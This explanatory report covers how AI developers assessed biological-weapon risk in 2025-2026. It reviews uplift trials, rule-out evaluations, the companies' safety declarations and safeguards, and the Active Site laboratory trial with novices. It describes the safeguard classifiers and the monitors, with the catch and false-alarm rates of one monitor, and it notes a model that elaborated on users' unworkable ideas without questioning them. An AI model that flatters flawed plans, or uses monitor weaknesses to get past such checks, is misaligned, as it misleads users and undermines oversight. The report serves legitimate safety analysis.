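In other trials, participants wrote a whole attack scenario instead of a single protocol. Ten biologists spent up to 16 hours each with Mythos Preview, and expert graders judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model would elaborate on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, which would especially hinder a novice. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a similar exercise in which five three-person teams it described as non-expert used Claude Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most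 steps, but every plan still had critical gaps.

The strongest sign that a model could substitute for expertise came from a defensive exercise. Six PhD biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, and the graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

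Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams are too few to establish that, because even if all six had been equally good, generalist teams would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. No team worked without the model, so the size of the specialists' advantage without it is also unknown.

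## Why did developers say they could no longer rule out dangerous capability?

Developers used to rule out dangerous capability in a new model by showing that it failed tests a dangerous model would pass. By the spring of 2025, the best models passed many of these tests, and the companies had no harder test that could determine whether the models were dangerous. Between May and August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards against biological misuse, though each said it had not established that the model crossed its threshold for dangerous capability. xAI also added safeguards to Grok 4, but judged the overall risk to be low.

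### The rule-out argument

The argument begins with a safety policy, in which a company names a capability threshold and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. Anthropic's policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The thresholds describe outcomes in the world, such as whether someone with an undergraduate science degree could obtain a biological weapon with the model's help. Nobody can safely test that. The company therefore tests something that a dangerous model would also have to be able to do, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment, and reasons as follows:

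1. A model that could help a novice make a weapon would pass this test.
2. This model fails the test.
3. So this model could not help a novice make a weapon.

If a model needs certain information to cause severe harm, and a test shows that it lacks that information, developers can rule out the danger. Passing the test doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous, because a harmless model might pass too, just as a medical student who passes anatomy may not be ready to operate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives this reasoning for the company's multiple-choice tests, which cover information that is necessary "but not sufficient" for causing severe harm.

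Anthropic calls such tests rule-out evaluations and distinguishes them from rule-in evaluations, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Rule-in evaluations are much harder to run because they usually involve human uplift trials. Most of the company's tests for Claude 4 were rule-out evaluations.

A low score is reassuring only if the test shows the model's full capability. A dangerous model might score low because it refused to answer or because the testers prompted it badly. This is why developers often test versions without refusal training, and why OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

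An invented example shows what happens when a test saturates. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would certainly pass the test. If *f* is the share of harmless models that also pass, the chance that a model is dangerous once it has passed is:

*P* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*f*)

A company might start by thinking there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and that any dangerous model would pass the test. If one in ten harmless models would also pass, a pass raises the chance of danger to about 53%. If nine in ten would, a pass raises it only to about 11%. A saturated test is like the second case. A pass is almost no evidence of danger, but the company can no longer get the failing result that would have cleared the model, so it still has to decide what to do about a risk of roughly 10%.

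Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards for models that reach a capability threshold, and also "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below" it. An undecided case therefore gets the stronger safeguards. If the policy had required them only after proof of danger, Anthropic could have released Claude Opus 4 without them on the same test results.

Companies apply the argument case by case. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but kept it at the lower level, ASL-2, even though Sonnet 4 had also beaten the expert baseline on the VCT and its scores on two long virology tasks fell in a middle range that required further evaluation. Anthropic cleared it based on the other evidence. Sonnet 4 gave less uplift in the planning trial, and Deloitte specialists who tested it found it similar to the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and clearly weaker than Opus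 4.

### Anthropic activates ASL-3

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far below" the relevant threshold to be released under ASL-2. But it had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and Anthropic expected its successors to approach the threshold soon. After the launch, the company decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the protections working before they were required and expected to need time to refine them.

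Anthropic had decided in advance to activate ASL-3, so the activation is weak evidence about Opus 4. The test results, which Anthropic published with the model on 22 May 2025, are better evidence. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Claude Opus 4" and described the new measures as "a precautionary, provisional action".

The results were mixed. In the planning trial, Opus 4's uplift came close to the level at which Anthropic would consider the risk unacceptable. The model also did better than its predecessor on long virology tasks, and several outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. But it did poorly on key steps in acquiring a weapon, and it was no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on short computational biology tasks and questions about engineering harmless organisms. Anthropic could confidently rule out the next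 threshold, ASL-4, which concerned substantial help for state weapons programmes.

Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. A model could therefore count as dangerous even if it added little to what rival models already offered. This baseline is useful for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, but not how much releasing one more model changes it.

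One of the two parts of Anthropic's new safeguards was meant to prevent misuse. For this part, Anthropic added classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The classifiers target long sequences of help rather than single facts that anyone could look up. Anthropic also set up slower monitoring of past conversations, rewards for people who reported ways to defeat the safeguards, and exemptions for vetted users with legitimate work.

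The other part protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who had them could run the model without safeguards. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. It said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

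### OpenAI's forecast and its High rating

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote, "We expect that upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology." It placed its current models, including o3, below that level. Under its policy, OpenAI could release a High model only once it was confident that safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk.

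OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about weapons development and could not definitively predict misuse. It was investing in wet-lab trials in which novices attempt harmless tasks, but was adding safeguards without waiting for the results, writing that "we don't think it's acceptable to wait and see" whether an attack occurs.

On 17 July, ChatGPT agent became the first model to get the High rating. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" cause severe biological harm, but was applying the rating as a precaution. It explained that earlier models had been close to High and that the agent was an incremental improvement on them. "Considered in isolation, each recent increase in capability may appear minor," it wrote, but several together could carry a model over the threshold.

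Comparing each model only with the one before it can miss a large total gain. If a company acts only when a model scores five points higher than its predecessor, and each new model gains two points, the score will rise by 20 points over ten new models without the company ever acting. Looking at the total gain avoids this mistake, but it does not show that the threshold lay between o3 and ChatGPT agent rather than one model earlier or three models later.

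OpenAI trained the agent to refuse help with weapons and to give only general answers about other hazardous biology. It also ran two monitors on all the agent's traffic. The first picks out conversations about biology, and the second, a reasoning model, checks whether a response is safe to show. On deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught about 84% of the content it was meant to catch, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI accepted these false alarms so that the monitor would miss less. The company banned users who sought help with biological threats, and planned a programme to give vetted researchers fuller answers.

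### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind defines a critical capability level as the point at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards, and uses an alert threshold to signal that a model is approaching that level. A model reaches the critical level for biology if it can significantly assist an attacker with few resources, substantially increasing the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. Google had judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any critical level.

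On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold. The company had not decided whether the model had reached the critical level itself. It said it "cannot rule out" that possibility, so it released the model with additional safeguards.

The finding relied mainly on expert judgment. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios with the model. They estimated how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with it, and how much time the attacker would save. They disagreed about the chance of success without the model, but thought the model gave substantially more help than web searches in some parts of the process. Google did not publish their estimates, and its account of the evidence includes no trial with novices.

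Gemini 2.5 Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on multiple-choice tests and often gave more detailed answers to open questions, but it did not consistently get past every major obstacle. Outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice. Google also said it had become better at spotting significant uplift by working with experts, so the warning may partly reflect better testing.

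Google's new measures included blocks on dangerous answers, automated and human review of usage, and action against abusive accounts. Before the model's release, an internal council reviewed the argument that these measures were enough.

### xAI's position on Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a listing for its cloud customers. A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had published no safety testing for it, although xAI had committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to being transparent about its risk assessments.

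xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, names biology as the "area of highest concern". Without safeguards, the developers' version of Grok 4 scored 60% on the text-only questions of the VCT and the consumer version scored 71%. On BioLP-bench, which tests for errors in laboratory protocols, they scored 47% and 44%, against 38.4% for experts. xAI set the VCT scores beside the virologists' average of 22.1%, but that average is for the whole test, including the questions with images, so the true lead is unclear.

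xAI neither declared that Grok 4 had crossed a threshold nor said that it could not rule this out. It concluded that, with its safeguards, the model "overall presents a low risk for malicious use and loss of control". This is compatible with the other companies' statements, because they were describing what their models could do without safeguards. In practice, xAI also took precautions. It cited Grok 4's strong biological capabilities as the reason for adding filters against help with critical steps towards a biological weapon.

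xAI made the boldest general claim of the four developers. It wrote, citing Brent and McKelvey, that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for creating biological weapons. It reported only benchmark scores, with no uplift trial of its own, and noted that a high score does not necessarily mean increased risk.

### Was ChatGPT agent more dangerous than o3?

OpenAI's two ratings are hard to reconcile with its test results. It described o3 as below High in June and treated ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family with more tools, as High in July. Yet the two models did about equally well on most of its biology tests, including those on faulty protocols, tacit knowledge and virology images. Specialists from Signature Science found that the agent could summarise published work on new biological threats, but saw no significant uplift in designing one.

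The agent differed most clearly from o3 in research that draws on many sources. Eight people at SecureBio tried the agent and judged it roughly equal to o3 on tasks that did not need such research and better on tasks that did. They thought this gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user. This difference matters because biological knowledge is scattered across many papers, but the evidence for it comes from small samples and the testers' impressions.

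The image-based virology test may also have been too easy to show an improvement by the agent. In OpenAI's report on o3, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version where the model picks one answer. When SecureBio gave them the all-or-nothing version, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version had reached its ceiling. But the agent also failed 15 VCT questions that o3 usually got wrong, so any gain in virology troubleshooting was probably small.

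OpenAI also reported a study of novices, mainly contractors with backgrounds in science or technology other than biology. They had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent and then took two one-hour quizzes, one about making the toxin abrin and the other about making anthrax. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions. Each person took one quiz with search engines but no language model, and the other with the agent. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

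| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points |

OpenAI had designed the study to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, or about 14 points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz. It tested whether the agent's effect was larger than this and found no evidence that it was (p = 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax). These p-values are high enough to be evidence against an effect that large, because the opposite test, of whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations, would give about 0.05 and 0.01. A ten-point gain on the abrin quiz would still be consistent with the data.

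The High rating concerned what the model could do without safeguards, whereas participants in this study used a pre-release version of the product with safeguards. The result therefore doesn't show that the rating was wrong. OpenAI presented it as evidence that the safeguards worked. The model may have known enough to help and refused, or it may have known too little. A third group using the agent without safeguards could have distinguished these explanations, but OpenAI did not include one.

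OpenAI's caution seems to have increased more than its models' measured ability. In February, it had already said that its models were on the cusp of helping novices, and five months later it treated a modest improvement as enough for a higher rating. If the February judgment was right, o3's rating may have been too low, rather than the agent's too high. The two models' safeguards also differed less than their ratings suggest, because OpenAI had already put early versions of the new safeguards on o3.

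The measured change was larger at Anthropic, where Opus 4 gave much more uplift in the planning trial than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had. Anthropic was also acting partly out of caution, since it had planned the safeguards before it saw how Opus 4 performed.

### Criticism of the companies' evidence

Outsiders could check only part of this evidence. Reed and colleagues compared each test in the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question from its biology tests or fully explained how the company had prompted the model.

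Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out human scores and compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Readers of Google's report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached the level of human experts. Under the rule-out argument, those tests could no longer show that the model lacked dangerous capability.

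No report stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. This is a serious gap, because a company that hasn't said in advance what would demonstrate danger can call any high score inconclusive. Anthropic's planning trial had the opposite problem, an upper threshold that even a perfect score might not have reached.

The companies had some reason for secrecy. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results as sensitive, but shared its full assessment with its outside testers. Google withheld its attack scenarios to prevent misuse. Ho and Berg accepted these reasons in part, but doubted that they explained all the secrecy, since a detail such as the range of possible scores would hardly help an attacker. They also found that companies tested their models to very different degrees. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3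 and o4-mini. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any, so a company may have published no warning because it had not tested for the danger.

Companies have a financial incentive to underreport risk, which worried Ho and Berg, but they could also gain from exaggerating it. A model that might help build weapons sounds powerful, and strict rules could burden smaller competitors. The wording of the 2025 declarations gives little sign of exaggeration. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stressed that they had not proved danger, and their safeguards sometimes blocked legitimate users. Still, "cannot rule out" is a convenient finding because it lets a company release a model without defending a claim that it is either harmless or dangerous.

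Stein-Perlman (2025), who tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies usually did not explain why strong test results indicated safety. A company that cannot show its model lacks dangerous abilities has to show that its safeguards work. After the declarations, Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that the evidence for the safeguards was uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that theirs were robust, but Google had disclosed almost nothing about how well its safeguards worked, and xAI had not explained what its filters did.

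Stein-Perlman was more sceptical about the companies' protections against theft of model weights. He thought Google's security was credible but too weak for the risk, and xAI's claim to be safe from criminal groups very implausible. He also noted that Anthropic had narrowed its security standard shortly before it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic exempted sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand (Anthropic, 2026). It had previously exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Stein-Perlman presumed that the company could not meet the earlier version, which the timing makes plausible but does not prove.

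Ho and Berg judged that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, even though they did not think existing tests gave strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They considered the risk plausible and hard to dismiss because the tests covered a good part of the process, the models did well on them, and the remaining obstacles were mostly physical ones that the tests could not measure. Their judgment came on 13 June, before the other three companies had published their findings, so it does not cover those findings.

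The verdict seems right for a policy that treats undecided cases as dangerous, though whether companies should have such a policy is a separate question. Two years of extra safeguards on a harmless model would use some computing power and inconvenience some biologists, while a few months without them on a dangerous model could contribute to mass deaths. Even so, Peppin and colleagues had warned in 2024 against relying on assessments that lack rigour and asked for tests with clear controls. Of the four companies, only Anthropic reported a trial comparing novices who used a model without safeguards with novices who had only the internet. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* agrees that uplift studies would be the strongest evidence, but argues that benchmarks are still useful as weaker evidence.

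### Ratings and thresholds in 2026

The companies have since rewritten their policies. Google DeepMind issued a third version of its framework in September 2025. That version kept the critical capability levels and the category that includes biological weapons, according to the company's *Frontier Safety Framework Report* on Gemini 3 Pro.

xAI, whose earlier policy was called the Risk Management Framework, published xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) on 31 December. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) applies it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For the later Grok 4.6, xAI emphasised how the model handled dangerous requests. In a test by the biology software company LatchBio, Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% both at refusing disguised hazardous tasks and at completing ordinary biological work.

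Anthropic made the largest changes. It rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. It now has two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help a person with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. This is similar to the threshold behind the ASL-3 decision of 2025. CB-2 is higher and concerns developing new weapons, which takes rare expertise and judgment.

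By 2 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) was treating Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and had concluded that none reached CB-2. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, only automated biology tests, without human trials or expert probing. The safeguards that the company introduced in 2025 for its most capable model had become standard even for a model as small as Haiku 5.5.

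Anthropic was also already taking precautions beyond CB-1. It judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2, but the model still has broader safeguards than the other two. These safeguards limit access to biology research abilities that people could use for good or harm.

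## Did the gains carry over to a real laboratory?

The large gains on written tasks have not yet clearly carried over to laboratory work. As of July 2026, Gupta and colleagues listed three studies that compared novices working in a laboratory with and without a language model. In all three, the model did not significantly increase the number of novices who finished the work.

Anthropic ran the earliest of these laboratory trials, in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic protocols. It saw no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did "surprisingly well", including the people who had only the internet. If most beginners fail because they lack tacit knowledge, meaning unwritten skill, most of these beginners should have failed. Anthropic took the results as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many people had suggested, though it stressed that the pilot was small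 and the protocols were easy.

Everyone in the pilot did so well that there was little room to measure uplift. A useful trial needed harder tasks and many more people, and Anthropic helped pay for one through the Frontier Model Forum.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot run by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The ten participants were employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Their task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, which took about three days. Five people had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

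Three of the five people with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who did not have o1. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in the o1 group's favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group had finished. The paper reports a total of three for the internet group, but its account of the separate attempts adds up to two.

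The Los Alamos researchers also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups. They concluded that the task was too easy to measure uplift well and recommended tasks that almost nobody could complete without a model.

Their observations may be more useful than their numbers. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that handled voice and video, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that didn't have one. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

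### How Active Site ran its trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran by far the largest of the three studies. It recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practice in the relevant techniques. All of them took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

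People in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, from August, GPT-5. None had safety classifiers switched on. People in the internet group could search, watch videos, and read papers and forums, but could not post questions. Active Site blocked their access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results.

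The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants began by learning to measure small volumes of liquid with a pipette. Then came the three tasks that Active Site called the core sequence:

- cell culture, which meant keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations
- molecular cloning, which meant joining pieces of DNA into two plasmids
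- virus production, which meant using cells to make a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself.

The last task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Active Site used unrelated, low-risk materials for the different tasks, so the products did not fit together into anything dangerous.

Each task came with a goal but no protocol. Participants had to work out a method, learn to use the equipment and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make unlimited attempts but could not study the subject between sessions.

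Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their samples did not. Everyone worked under a pseudonym. Two couriers collected the samples, and the scientists assessed them in batches that mixed the two groups.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Developers might well prefer a trial that finds no uplift, but it would have been hard for that preference to affect the main finding, because the trial was blinded and Active Site registered its analysis plan before anyone could see the results by group.

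### What the novices achieved

Very few people in either group completed the core sequence, and the models did not increase the number. Hong and colleagues report the rates for the core sequence and cell culture, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives rounded figures for the other tasks.

| Task | With models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
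| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |

These P-values come from one-sided tests of whether the models improved performance. A two-sided test, which would also cover the possibility that the models worsened it, would give a P-value of roughly 0.1 for cell culture.

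The model group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the core sequence, because its successes were spread across different people. In that group, 14 people succeeded at virus production and 12 at cloning, but only four at both. In the internet group, nine succeeded at virus production, 14 at cloning, and five at both. The model group would have been ahead if two more of its successful virus producers had also finished cloning.

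Models seem to have helped most with cell culture. People who had them succeeded about six days sooner on average than people who didn't, and those who succeeded made a median of three attempts instead of four.

People with models also got further through the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and producing a first correct plasmid. A larger share of the group with models than of the group without them reached each step except the last step of cloning.

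The score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not separate tests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few extra people who start a task and persist can put their group ahead at every step. Hong and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for this order, and estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI models helped people get further. This is decent evidence that the models helped somewhat, but not that they helped people produce a finished virus.

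### Which analyses Active Site planned in advance

Active Site registered its main outcome, completion of the core sequence, before the trial began. It also planned to compare the groups on each task and on one intermediate milestone per task. The model group did better on the milestones for every task except virus production, where the groups were almost equal, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

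Because so few participants finished, the researchers replaced their planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers. They also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, in line with what their own staff could produce from the small quantities of plasmid available. They made both changes before they knew which participants were in which group, so they could not have chosen either change to favour one group.

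The model group's six-day lead in cell culture was statistically significant (P = 0.02). The only significant difference in success rates came from a planned analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. Among them, 79.7% of the model group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture (P = 0.025). Each group had 64 of these people, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the gap. But Active Site tested four tasks this way without correcting for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used in 2024 would have required a P-value below 0.0125.

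The most widely quoted figure is an estimate that AI models make success at a "typical" task 1.4 times as likely. Active Site had not planned this estimate, which Hong and colleagues produced after seeing how few people had finished. They fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, assuming that some people are more skilled than others and that the effect of AI is broadly similar across tasks. This lets the results for cell culture and pipetting, which had many successes, inform the estimates for tasks with few. The best estimate was 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive.

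For the core sequence, the model group's observed success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but the same method gives a combined estimate of 1.32 times, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The reliability of this estimate depends on whether AI affects the different tasks in similar ways. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the models gave good instructions for cell culture but often gave wrong answers about cloning.

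### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Based on pilot work, Active Site had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large, a probability known as its statistical power.

The planners' assumptions were furthest off for cloning and virus production. They had assumed success rates of 58.5% without models and 85.5% with them for cloning, and 42% and 63% for virus production. The real rates for both tasks were below 20% in both groups. For cell culture they had assumed 53% and 58%, which was close for the internet group and too low for the model group. The models therefore helped most with cell culture, where the planners had expected the smallest gain.

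Low success rates make a difference harder to detect. In the internet group, five people completed the core sequence and 71 did not, so the odds of success were 5 to 71. Doubling the odds to 10 to 71 would give a success rate of 12.3%, or nine or ten people in a group of 77. Tripling them would give a rate of 17.4%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

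If models doubled the odds, a trial of this size would miss the effect nearly two times out of three. By the usual formula, a trial would need around 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting it.

The trial's 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. That rules out a gain close to the 21.6 points Active Site had planned for, at least among novices like these using mid-2025 models. But in relative terms, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, so models could have more than doubled a low success rate without the trial detecting it.

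The result also cannot be used to estimate the chance that a novice could make a weapon. Active Site provided the laboratory and the materials, simplified the cloning, and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one project. Its stand-in virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza.

### Why did high test scores not lead to more success?

Several models in the trial had beaten most virologists on the VCT, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, models from the same generation made novices much more accurate on written tasks. Some of that benefit did not carry over to laboratory work. A good explanation has to account for the similar results in the two groups as well as the low success rate in both.

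The results fit the traditional explanation, lack of hand skill, less well than one might expect. Pipetting is almost pure hand skill, yet about four in five participants eventually met a strict accuracy standard. Half of the model group had done so within about two days, and half of the internet group within about three. Cell culture requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it with no mentor and no model. If somatic knowledge were the main obstacle to uplift, models should have been least useful here, but they seem to have been most useful.

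Both groups of participants named YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique better than text. However, the ranking counts each model separately, so it does not show that YouTube helped more than all the models combined.

Wrong answers from the models explain the cloning result better. Participants began the cloning task at a computer, where they had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. Active Site originally counted 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 56 of whom requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to make both plasmids, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work.

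*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, checked that count against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people whom Active Site had recorded as requesting the correct DNA had also requested several other pieces, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a combination that could not have worked, and another four used the right DNA with the wrong method.

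That leaves 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore about 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work. The other 17 failed despite having a workable plan, so the physical work remained a real obstacle. But more people in the model group (31) failed because of a bad plan.

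These numbers describe only the model group, so they cannot show on their own that models misled more people than web searches did. Hong and colleagues found that people with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group did, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate.

A bad plan would have mattered less if the novices had recognised it. They had weeks to notice that their cloning was not working, but 31 of them were still using an unworkable combination or method on their final attempt. A trained biologist would probably have checked the DNA sequences and found the mistake. The novices seemed to sense that something was wrong, because those with models became less convinced over time that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

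Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had predicted this weakness. It also helps to explain why the VCT was a poor guide. Experts wrote the test's questions, but a novice whose cloning has failed may not know to ask about the choice of DNA.

Poor use of the models is harder to assess. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models at all. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, but the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models. Some of those people may have uploaded images to Claude.

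The heaviest users did not do significantly better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check whether more use led to better results. But the estimate is so imprecise that heavy use could have more than doubled the odds of success or reduced them somewhat. The amount of use is also a poor measure of skill, because people whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help.

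The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite in its own laboratory studies. Novices with a model succeeded at hard tasks, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed, though the institute has not published the numbers. This correlation may also be misleading, since motivated people may both ask more questions and work harder. Rodriguez and colleagues provide more direct evidence that prompting mattered. They found that mid-2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do.

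Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Participants with access to models had about 1.8 times the odds of those without. Previous experience with language models made no visible difference.

Lack of time probably held down the results for virus production, which people could attempt only after succeeding at cell culture. Half of the model group had reached that point after 31 days, and half of the internet group after 45. The cell culture task was open for about 53 days, so a typical person with models had about three weeks left for virus production, and a typical person without them had about one week. This head start may be the whole reason more people with models produced the virus. In a longer trial, the internet group might have caught up, or the model group might have used its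 lead to complete more sequences.

More time might not have helped the people who were stuck on cloning, because they were repeating a plan that could not work. The most convincing explanation for their failure is that they received bad advice and, as novices, could not recognise that it was bad.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge and infrastructure

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people thought the trial confirmed that tacit knowledge protects against biological misuse, while others thought it showed only that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The sceptics about AI risk have a reasonable case, because participants had a well-equipped laboratory, free materials, eight weeks and some of the world's best AI models, and about 19 out of 20 still failed to complete a simplified sequence of steps with a harmless virus.

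Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that bioweapons work depends on shared know-how as well as hand skill. In her account of the Soviet anthrax programme, crucial know-how belonged to a team, and others could learn it only by working alongside its members for a long time. Active Site did not test this, because its participants worked alone. If she is right, a novice working alone with a model would lack know-how that neither the model nor a few more weeks of practice could supply.

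SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that critics treat very different skills as one barrier. They rank these skills by learning time. Manual techniques such as pipetting take days with supervision or weeks without it. Carrying out a whole protocol and recognising common failures take weeks to months. Adapting a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years.

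They accept that the skills at the top of this scale are a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which are common. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and about 7,500 students, including teenagers, take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems.

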